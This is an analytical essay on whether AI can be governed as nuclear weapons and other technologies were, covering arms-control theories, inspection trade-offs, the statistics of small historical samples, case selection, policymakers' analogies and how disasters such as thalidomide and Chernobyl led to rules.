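For AI, they regard a similar compromise as the most feasible multilateral option, which they call "NPT+" after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A small club of powers would keep the most advanced AI, prevent its spread, agree on norms for using it and share the economic benefits. Other countries could use the models over the internet without holding the weights, which would partly substitute for building their own. Club members would not have to give up anything irreplaceable.

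But NPT+ would do little about dangers that its own members create. It would be enough only if members had less reason to take risks as AI improved, as happened with warheads. If every more capable model offered a further military advantage, they would keep racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim to know which is more likely.

They also think limits on development would be easier to agree on while companies lead the field, because governments can bind companies more easily than one another. But they doubt that governments will keep leaving AI to companies.

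An analyst who changes the aim should therefore change the ratings too. Suppose a government only wants AI developers to report serious accidents. A company loses far less by doing this than by giving up its best model, so the rating for low forgone benefit might rise from 0.1 to 0.8 (again an invented figure). The government would not have to tell harmful uses from harmless ones in advance, so the analyst could drop separability. The other five conditions then average 0.6, which passes, and their minimum is 0.4, four times as high as before. The weakest condition is now verifiability, because a company might be able to hide an accident.

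## How do the conditions change one another's effects?

An average gives each condition a fixed weight, and a minimum ignores every condition except the lowest. Neither allows for an interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on the level of another. Inspection, for example, usually makes a treaty easier to accept because each side can check on the other. But if a site holds many unrelated secrets, its owner may prefer no treaty to letting foreigners in.

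This table gives invented probabilities that two rivals will agree on a treaty.

| | Few other secrets at the site | Many other secrets at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty without inspections | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Treaty with inspections | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Statisticians write such a relationship as y = a + bx + cz + dxz. Here y is the probability of agreement, x is 1 if the treaty has inspections and 0 if not, and z is 1 if the site holds many other secrets and 0 if it holds few. The top-left cell is 0.3, so a = 0.3. Inspections add 0.5 when there are few secrets, so b = 0.5. Secrets make no difference without inspections, so c = 0. The last cell is 0.1, so d = −0.7. The effect of inspections is therefore b + dz, which is +0.5 in the left column and −0.2 in the right.

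A simple sum has no dxz term, so it gives inspections the same weight everywhere. The best single weight is +0.15, which is wrong in both columns. A list of necessary conditions doesn't work either. Inspections aren't necessary here, since rivals sometimes agree without them, and a list of this kind can't show that inspections sometimes do harm.

### Seeing too little and seeing too much

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), apply this idea to arms control. They start from separability, which they call distinguishability, and judge it by whether the military and civilian versions of a technology look different, develop along different paths, are found in different places and take a long time to convert. The harder the versions are to tell apart, the more an inspector has to see.

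Vaynman and Volpe combine separability with integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated, while "niche" ones have only a few uses, however important. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector will learn about other things, which makes it dangerous to disclose information. Low separability makes cheating hard to detect. They expect cooperation to fail when a technology has both problems, which they call the "dead zone".

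To test this, they examined all 24 technologies that, by their definition, states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Five of these changed category over time, making 29 episodes. The table shows how many led to an arms control agreement.

| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones and space technology since 1970 are also in the zone, and no agreement covers them.

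Space technology shows how a change of category can affect arms control. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell what they were for, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the 1980s satellites were guiding armies and merchant ships, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections risked disclosing too much.

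Nuclear technology had only one of the two problems. Klyman and Piliero thought its peaceful and military uses were fairly easy to separate, but Vaynman and Volpe disagree, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. In their view, states accepted close inspection because nuclear technology was isolated, so a visitor to a reactor learned little about the country's tanks or aircraft. If they are right, AI differs from nuclear technology more in how widely people use it than in how hard its uses are to tell apart.

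The results fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The bottom row has only 11 episodes, and victors imposed three of the 18 agreements in the top row on defeated countries. The table also counts signed agreements whether or not states kept them. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, knowing how the negotiations had ended. Their prediction of a "severe but surmountable" problem for niche technologies that are hard to tell apart is also difficult to refute. They count both the successful nuclear treaty and a failed 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers as strong support for it.

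They place AI in the dead zone. The signs of a military purpose would lie deep in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because the same code might reveal much else. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, although states could then respond only after the damage was done. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, also thinks AI mostly resists formal arms control, and she cites a lack of political will as a further reason. She prefers informal commitments, such as a promise not to launch cyber operations against another state's nuclear command systems.

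Two things make the dead-zone verdict on AI less certain. First, Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their data are therefore weaker evidence about AI than about drones. Second, their forecast concerns military applications. Under a limit on the size of all training runs, inspectors would only have to count FLOP, not separate military from civilian work. But they would still have to do this in data centres that hold many other people's secrets.

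### How much inspection is enough?

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) uses a mathematical model to examine when inspection can satisfy both sides. State B could build new weapons, and state A wants to stop it. In each period, B can attempt to build them at a cost of k, with probability λ of success. A's monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ.

A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war. Call this saving S. A can use it to reward B for complying, and can withdraw the reward if it catches B cheating. Let G be what B would gain from having the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. If we ignore the discount that states apply to future benefits, B will comply when

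[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, since A will find out when the weapons appear or when its monitoring detects the attempt. The right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost.

Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 2 (all invented values). The right side is then 10 and the left side is 4 + 16τ, so A must have at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt. If its satellites and spies give it only a 20% chance, it also needs inspectors.

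But A's inspectors may also learn how to attack B more effectively. Beyond some point, more openness would let A gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If that point is a detection rate of 60%, the two sides can choose any rate between 37.5% and 60%. If it is 30%, no level of inspection can sustain a deal, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could let A see everything. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that inspections cost nothing and that the limits do no harm to civilian industry. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made cheating easy to see but deprived everyone of cars and lorries. Likewise, a ban on all large data centres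 would be easier to check than a ban on certain training runs, but countries would have to give up much more.

They find the same trade-off in three periods. Between the wars, states limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspectors. British officials feared that inspections would reveal how low their military stocks were. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to remove him from power. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans might therefore have helped his enemies overthrow him.

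The third period is the Cold War, which also shows how technology can reduce the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed inspecting a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with intrusive but limited inspections in 1987.

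A comparable device for AI would report whether a cluster of chips had exceeded an agreed number of FLOP, but reveal nothing about the model weights, data or code. It would raise τ while revealing little else to a rival. Baker's case for inspecting AI depends on this missing device, and better satellites couldn't replace it. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state has complied, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt its neutrality.

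The two studies, both co-written by Vaynman, differ on why the superpowers limited their long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because they now sat in underground silos while the rockets still stood on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped. For AI, the silo explanation suggests an option besides better sensors. Developers could move the most powerful training runs to separate sites with few other secrets.

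### Supply, rivalry and trust

The strength of a chokepoint depends on time and on how governments use it, since restrictions create a market for substitutes, as Horowitz and Kahn argued. For example, a country that can reliably buy reactor fuel gains little from building a uranium enrichment plant, but would gain a great deal if it were cut off. The American policy described in New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* is therefore to supply partners that accept inspections and agree to get American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material. American diplomats also press these partners to rely on the commercial fuel market. The policy shows what officials think preserves a chokepoint, but not how many years it adds. A rating of 0.7 for AI's chokepoint would similarly need a date and an assumption about how tightly governments will restrict access.

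A small number of actors makes a treaty easier to negotiate, but it can also make each side more afraid of the other. When only two powers matter, anything one reveals goes straight to its main enemy. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament compared what each superpower would learn from inspections and recommended limiting them to protect American secrets, even though nothing else could confirm Soviet compliance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending more on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that inspection matters only if both sides already want a deal. Cutting the number of actors from twenty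 to two may therefore help much less if the remaining two are the United States and China.

Trust matters more when the technology is complicated. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to help the Soviet Union, Russia and China make their nuclear weapons and materials safer. One technology in these discussions was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports his finding that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. With a simple device, a government might only need to describe the idea.

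Ding considers whether AI could have an equivalent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the nuclear locks as a precedent but warns that technical help might also make Chinese AI more capable. It suggests that cooperation on risk management or incident reporting may be safer. Such cooperation would also require less trust, which the United States and China have little of. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official cooperation between the two countries even on nuclear security, although their experts met near Beijing in July 2026.

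### More than one route to an agreement

Charles Ragin, whose test for necessary conditions appeared earlier, also developed qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions lead to an outcome. The analyst lists every combination in a "truth table", records the outcome of the cases that fit each one, and then removes any condition that makes no difference.

Vaynman and Volpe did not use this method, but their data show how it works. Technologies that were easy to tell apart led to agreements whether they were niche or integrated, so the analyst can shorten the two combinations to one condition: easy to tell apart. Niche technologies that were hard to tell apart succeeded only three times out of six, which suggests that something is missing. In two of the failures, early firearms and hypersonic missiles, states had other reasons for not wanting limits.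 If the analyst adds "states want limits" as a condition, the record improves to three out of four. Accepting that as good enough, she could write:

agreement = easy to tell apart OR (niche AND states want limits)

Being niche is neither necessary nor sufficient here, but it was essential to the route nuclear technology took. Adding up the conditions' separate effects would give it some credit in every case, while listing only the necessary conditions would omit it. The formula is circular unless the analyst uses evidence other than the outcome to judge whether states wanted limits. On Vaynman and Volpe's ratings, AI fits neither route, so an optimist would have to propose another, such as one that relies on a monitoring device that exposes very little information.

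### Same ratings, different verdicts

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist accept the invented ratings from the previous section, in which AI scores 0.7 for a physical chokepoint and 0.2 for separability. They also agree that governability is 0 for a technology with neither, 1 for one with both, and 0.4 for one with separability alone. They disagree only about a technology with a perfect chokepoint and no separability. The optimist gives it 0.8, because governments that control the chips can limit everyone's training without sorting good uses from bad. The pessimist gives it 0.2, because governments won't cut off chips that hospitals and banks need, so they have to know which buyers to refuse.

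The optimist's formula is 0.8x + 0.4z − 0.2xz and the pessimist's is 0.2x + 0.4z + 0.4xz, where x is the chokepoint and z is separability.

| | Chokepoint | Separability | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Cryptography | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| AI | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

If a technology needs a score of 0.5 to count as governable, both analysts are right about nuclear technology and cryptography, but they reach opposite verdicts on AI. To resolve that disagreement, they need a past technology that had a strong chokepoint and poor separability. More research on chips or misuse wouldn't help, because they already agree on the ratings.

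Nuclear technology may count against the pessimist's formula. If Vaynman and Volpe are right that its uses are hard to tell apart, its separability might be 0.2 instead of 0.6. The pessimist's score for it would then fall to 0.33, and she would have to explain why controls on it worked as well as they did. Her best answer is that nuclear technology is niche and AI is not, but that adds a third condition to the formula, and she has even fewer cases to test it with.

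## How much can a few dozen historical cases prove?

Anyone who tries to test formulas like these soon runs out of cases. If each of the six conditions is rated present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Scharre and Lamberth's survey of arms control has 41 attempts with a known outcome, so at least 23 combinations would have no example, even if every attempt had a different combination. If the attempts were spread across the combinations at random, about 34 would have no example. Rating each condition low, medium or high would raise the number of combinations to 729.

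Researchers can avoid this problem by using fewer conditions. Vaynman and Volpe used two, which gave them four boxes with at least two episodes in each, but they had to leave out other influences such as chokepoints. The box that AI falls into still has only five episodes.

On the invented ratings used earlier, AI meets three of the six conditions. It is hard to name a past technology that meets only the same three. The analyst therefore has to guess from technologies that differ from AI on at least one condition, and each rule for combining the conditions is a different way of making that guess.

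### Estimating a success rate

Suppose she sets the conditions aside and asks only how often restraint works. She finds ten comparable attempts, three of which succeeded. If she starts with a "flat prior", treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, her estimate is (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2), which is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. She can also calculate a 95% interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate if her assumptions are right.

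| Successes | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 61% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| 25 of 41 | 60% | 46% to 74% |

If restraint succeeded in three of ten cases, its true success rate could be anywhere from about one in nine to more than half. The last row uses the totals from Scharre and Lamberth's survey, and even that interval includes 50%.

Few people start with a flat prior. Suppose an optimist starts as if she had already seen three extra successes, and a pessimist as if he had seen three extra failures. Before looking at any cases, she puts the success rate at 80% and he puts it at 20%. After the same ten cases, she puts it at 47% and he puts it at 27%. They are still 20 points apart, though both have reasoned correctly. After the 41 cases in the survey, they would be at 63% and 57%, so a larger sample would remove most of the disagreement,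 provided they accepted that all 41 were relevant to AI.

Claims about necessary conditions need even more cases. Suppose all eight known successes share a condition, such as low forgone benefit. If 31% of all successes lacked that condition, the chance that all eight would have it would be 0.69⁸, or about 5%. By the usual 5% standard, eight successes therefore rule out only exception rates above about 31%. Ruling out rates above 10% would take 29 successes without an exception, and ruling out rates above 5% would take 59. Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that great powers have not given up weapons they couldn't replace rests on far fewer cases.

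### Cases that share a cause

These calculations also treat the cases as independent, like coin tosses, but many of the best-known cases are not. The treaties on outer space, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, missile defences and intermediate-range missiles all depended on relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hatz, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counts Cold War dynamics as part of the nuclear domain because she thinks nobody can fully understand nuclear governance without them. One weapon also affected agreements on another, since the hydrogen bomb made germ weapons easier to give up.

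Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If n cases fall into groups of m, they count as about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. If ρ were 0.3 (an invented value), forty cases in four groups of ten would count as 40 ÷ 3.7, or about 11, and the intervals would be nearly twice as wide.

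Even cases that look like separate trials may be connected. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) calls the wartime race for the bomb "something of a natural experiment", because all five major powers attempted it. But the American programme went two years without realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, and learned this from the British. Soviet spies then took a great deal of information from both countries. Ord can still compare how the five programmes handled particular obstacles, but they are not five independent tests of whether a country can build a bomb.

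### Which cases get onto the list

The list of cases leaves out both successes and failures. Some successes are missing because, as Maas pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), people seldom remember weapons that nobody built. Few people know that Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had plans for one about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Maas thinks that people who do come across such a project too readily assume it could never have worked.

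Ord's history shows how unreliable that assumption can be. During the war, American, British and Soviet engineers gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium because of practical problems, and an observer in 1945 could reasonably have concluded that the technology didn't work. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with techniques that already existed, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

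Still, not every abandoned project is evidence of restraint. Maas's examples include a programme to develop "machines that think", which the American military research agency DARPA ended in the early 1990s to spend the money on more applied computing. That decision is weak evidence about whether people would give up AI because it was dangerous.

Researchers can also leave out failures, especially when they start from famous successes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from economics. Scholars had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), found that all five governments tightly controlled workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. Within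 East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the whole developing world it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The earlier studies had left out slow-growing countries, which repressed workers just as often.

She also tested Theda Skocpol's claim, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. In Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires, Geddes found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years. Two revolutions happened without a defeat, and only Bolivia's, in 1952, fitted the theory. Geddes accepts that this doesn't disprove the theory, because she didn't choose the countries at random and defeat is a crude measure of threat.

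Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba gave a similar warning in their 1994 textbook *Designing Social Inquiry*. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a 1996 article by David Collier and James Mahoney, considers why researchers should worry about biased selection even if they only want to explain the cases they are studying.

People feared the crossbow and the bombing of cities but failed to restrain either. Someone who studied only successful treaties would miss such cases, and might conclude that fear leads to control because the parties feared the weapon every time. Successes alone can test whether a condition is necessary, but not whether it is also present in failures. A list of signed treaties has a subtler flaw, like the East Asian sample. Governments seldom sign unless a deal already looks workable, so the list leaves out the three failed attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons.

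The missing cases could raise or lower the estimate. If the analyst with three successes in ten discovered ten forgotten technologies that people had deliberately given up, her estimate would rise from 33% to 64%, whereas ten forgotten negotiations that had collapsed would lower it to 18%. Both kinds of case exist, and nobody knows how many there are of each.

### What counts as a success

Two analysts with the same list of cases can still disagree about which attempts worked. The NPT and the American controls on encryption can each count as a success or a failure, depending on how the analyst defines success.

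| Case | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Few states have nuclear weapons | Success |
| NPT | The nuclear powers have disarmed | Failure |
| NPT | The treaty itself, more than cost or American pressure, kept the number low | Disputed |
| Encryption controls | Ordinary products had weak encryption for years | Largely a success |
| Encryption controls | Determined foreign users could not get strong encryption | Failure |
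| Encryption controls | The controls lasted | Failure |

Even the simplest test of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on what the analyst counts as success. If ten of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that Maas mentions produced a bomb, between 68% and 74% did not. But many governments stopped for reasons that had little to do with the treaty, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it. Boudreaux and colleagues call the treaty a relative success by comparison with the failed Baruch Plan, a much easier standard to meet than abolition.

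These choices can decide a study's result when the sample is small. Suppose the analyst with ten cases coded both the NPT and the encryption controls as failures, because she took their goals to be abolishing nuclear weapons and keeping encryption from determined users. A colleague who took the goals to be keeping the number of nuclear states small and delaying the spread of encryption for a long time would code both as successes. He would then have five successes in ten and estimate a success rate of 50% instead of 33%. Neither has made a factual mistake, and their intervals overlap too much to tell from the data which rate is closer to the truth.

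A study's end date can affect its conclusion as much as the test it uses. Geddes describes a study by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that competing groups in Chile would eventually learn that driving up prices was futile. His figures ended in 1961, just after inflation had fallen from 33% to 5% and then risen to 10%. Figures up to 1972 show no sign of such learning, and the two years of lower inflation were probably due to the policies of one conservative government. Verdicts on the encryption controls also depended on when they were made, and AI rules have an even shorter record.

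Analysts could limit the damage by writing down the aim and the end date before they code any outcomes. If a case is still disputed, they could publish the result under each coding.

### How officials choose their comparisons

Most policymakers reason from one or two cases they already have in mind rather than counting cases. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* quotes Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, who called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers".

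*Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford 2015) summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's explanations of which past cases come to leaders' minds. Leaders favour events they lived through, events that marked their generation, and the last war their country fought. Mumford adds events everybody knows, such as the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler. None of these reasons has much to do with how closely the old situation resembles the new one.

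People can also draw different lessons from the same event. Mumford cites accounts by the journalist Bob Woodward in which several members of the American government had the Vietnam War in mind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush worried about losing public support. Colin Powell saw another war without a coherent plan, and Donald Rumsfeld wanted no pauses in the bombing. Officials who agreed that AI was like nuclear technology might still disagree about whether to copy the inspections, the deterrence or the secrecy.

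It is harder to establish whether such comparisons influence decisions, since a politician may pick one afterwards to win support for a choice already made. Mumford believes that this use has grown since 2001, though he supports the claim with examples rather than a count of cases. Yuen Foong Khong's book *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how American officials compared Vietnam with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argues that the comparisons shaped what the officials thought as well as what they told the public. Gavan Duffy later criticised the book for neglecting the larger structures within which the officials acted. In *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* (2002), Khong replied that Duffy had failed to judge the book by the outcomes it set out to explain.

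Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* to help officials use history better. They mainly warn that analogies can mislead "when differences in context are not recognized and accounted for", in the words of the Wilson Center's *The Promise and Perils of Historical Analogy*. They advise officials to start with the present situation by separating what they know, what they don't know and what they are assuming, and only then to examine the comparisons that people in the room are making. According to The Good Men Project's account of the book, when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia and Germany's annexation of Austria.

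Another case is the American swine flu programme of 1976. Krause (2006) recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the 1918 influenza pandemic "loomed large" when officials chose to begin mass vaccination. The pandemic they expected never came. A National Academies account of the episode recommends stating such judgements about risk as numerical probabilities, because people who give different figures then have to explain why. Some of the scientists involved did estimate the chance of an epidemic, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and doing so made them uncomfortable.

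Jervis's explanations suggest that an engineer who lived through the encryption disputes of the 1990s will compare AI to encryption, while a retired arms inspector will compare it to uranium. Each may know their own case very well, which makes the comparison feel stronger than it is.

### What one case can show

Historians have a good reply to much of this arithmetic. One case can contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, and some of them can settle why the case turned out as it did. In the method political scientists call process tracing, the researcher works out what the letters, minutes, budgets and order of events would look like if each rival explanation were true, then checks them against the record.

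Suppose a government cancelled a weapons programme and a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that inspections were the reason. The table shows how two kinds of evidence should change that estimate. The chances in the middle columns are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if inspections were the reason | Chance if they were not | Her belief if she finds it | Her belief if she doesn't |
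|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers knew about the inspections before they decided | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| A private minute gives the inspections as the reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Checking what the ministers knew is what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a "hoop test", because an explanation that fails it is almost certainly wrong. The private minute is a "smoking gun", because finding it nearly proves the explanation, though its absence means little. She can reach either result without studying a second country.

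But her percentages depend on how often she thinks ministers write down their real reasons, which she judges from what she knows about other ministers. Seawright and Gerring (2008) similarly note in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that background cases often play a key, informal role in the study of a single case. Process tracing therefore needs fewer cases than statistics does, but it still has problems of selection and memory.

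One case can also refute a sweeping claim. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, according to Ord. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to make quick use of poorer ore. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Controlling nearly all of the best supply of a scarce input is therefore not always enough to stop a rival. The case doesn't show that chip controls will fail in the same way, but people who rely on those controls need to explain why substitutes for the best chips will be harder to find than substitutes for the best ore were.

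### Two nuclear histories and their cautions

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951. They warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they advise against treating the failure of the Baruch Plan as the main evidence. They instead examine how people formed beliefs and made decisions along the way.

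Their evidence counts heavily against the hopeful explanation that a better-drafted plan would have succeeded. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb when the plan appeared, and he opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials hoped to keep their monopoly for years. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each strong enough to produce it. They think the plan could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in late 1945 or the two powers had been militarily equal. But if each of several causes was enough to sink the plan, the episode can't show which of them matters most, which is what the people arguing about AI want to know. The evidence is also lopsided, because historians have written much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

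The most useful findings are about bargaining. The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, secrecy about its research and secrecy about its uranium, and that his own government wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. The same difficulty could arise in any deal where one side is ahead and the parties have to act in stages, including a deal on AI.

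Other findings transfer less well. AI differs from nuclear weapons in familiar ways, such as its commercial value and the lead of private companies. Zaidi and Dafoe add that its accident risks are harder to see than those of a bomb that had destroyed two cities, and they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. All of these differences make AI harder to control. But Zaidi and Dafoe also think today's great powers know more about one another and have less directly opposed interests than the superpowers did, which would make control easier. An analyst who wants to adjust the nuclear record for AI therefore has to weigh these differences against each other and has no second case to compare.

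Ord is just as careful, and tells readers to treat his history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". He notes that the world is not on the brink of total war and that the new technologies are not weapons, so he hopes they will not produce the same kind of race. He also stresses the role of chance. For three years a poorly run committee held up the American bomb project, and its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. Over the next three years the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the project as it had in the previous three. A slightly different sequence of meetings might have delayed the bomb until after the war, and historians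 would now be drawing different lessons from it.

That kind of account could still help the optimist and pessimist who disagreed about a technology with a strong chokepoint and poor separability. A historian could take one government that controlled the supply of a widely used good and trace what happened when hospitals, banks or manufacturers asked for it. If officials regularly gave in, the pessimist's reasoning would look sounder. But the pessimist's formula gives such a technology a score of 0.2 and the optimist's gives it 0.8, and no one could tell from a single case which number is right for AI.

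## Can a disaster make a technology governable?

The ratings in the earlier examples were fixed, but a single event can change some of them. A government that won't restrain AI this year might after a serious accident. Political scientists have studied this possibility since 1984, when John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" for a crisis, disaster or powerful symbol that draws officials' attention to a problem.

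### From an event to a rule

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the first, problems compete for officials' attention. In the second, experts and campaigners work on solutions, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, usually briefly. A disaster mostly affects the first stream, so it may change little if nobody has a solution ready or political opposition is strong.

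Thomas Birkland later made the idea precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that his focusing events are sudden and fairly rare. They cause harm or reveal that harm is possible, they affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

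Combining these ideas, an event leads to a lasting rule if six things happen:

1. People see a harm or a near miss.
2. They broadly agree on what caused it, and so on what a rule should prevent.
3. The public and the press pay attention.
4. Someone already has a proposal that seems to fit.
5. A coalition forms that is strong enough to adopt it.
6. The rule survives once attention fades, usually because an agency, a budget or a legal duty keeps it going.

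The process that leads from a harmful event to a lasting rule can stop at any step. If each of the last five steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, only about 17% of harmful events produce such a rule.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 got through all six. It broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. American school shootings attract just as much attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after an event, groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. Even a new law may achieve little. DeLeo and colleagues note that many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

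### What a shock can change

Of the six conditions for control, a disaster most directly affects the shared perception of danger. It can also make people more willing to forgo benefits. The technology is as useful as before, but voters may accept a loss they would have refused a month earlier, and companies may fear lawsuits or lose customers.

A disaster doesn't create a physical chokepoint, reduce the number of capable actors, or make harmful uses easier to separate from harmless ones. It also doesn't give inspectors a way to see what a chip has computed, though frightened governments might fund research on such a method or admit inspectors they had kept out.

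How much this matters depends on how an analyst combines the conditions. In the invented ratings used earlier, AI averaged 0.42, with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose a disaster raised the rating for shared danger from 0.5 to 1 and the one for low forgone benefit from 0.1 to 0.4. The average would rise to 0.55, enough to pass, but the minimum would rise only to 0.2, because the rating for separability would not change. Fear can also intensify an arms race, as it did when Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima.

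### Eight shocks

The table compares five shocks that led to rules with three that produced little or nothing.

| Shock | Did people agree on the cause? | Was a proposal ready? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Yes | Yes, a stalled Senate bill | American drug law of 1962 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Largely | Yes, a draft treaty | Partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 |
| India's nuclear test, 1974 | Yes | Partly, a list of sensitive exports | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
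| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Not fully until after the treaty | Yes, talks were under way | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, on the late warning | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Two conventions within five months |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Yes | Within a year | The plan of 1946 failed |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | No | No | No new rule |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | No | Partly | Some American rules on pathogen research, no binding global ones |

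Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but his bill was stalled until newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of it within three months. The law's best-known requirement was that companies prove their drugs work, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was its safety. The law's contents came as much from the bill Kefauver already had as from the disaster.

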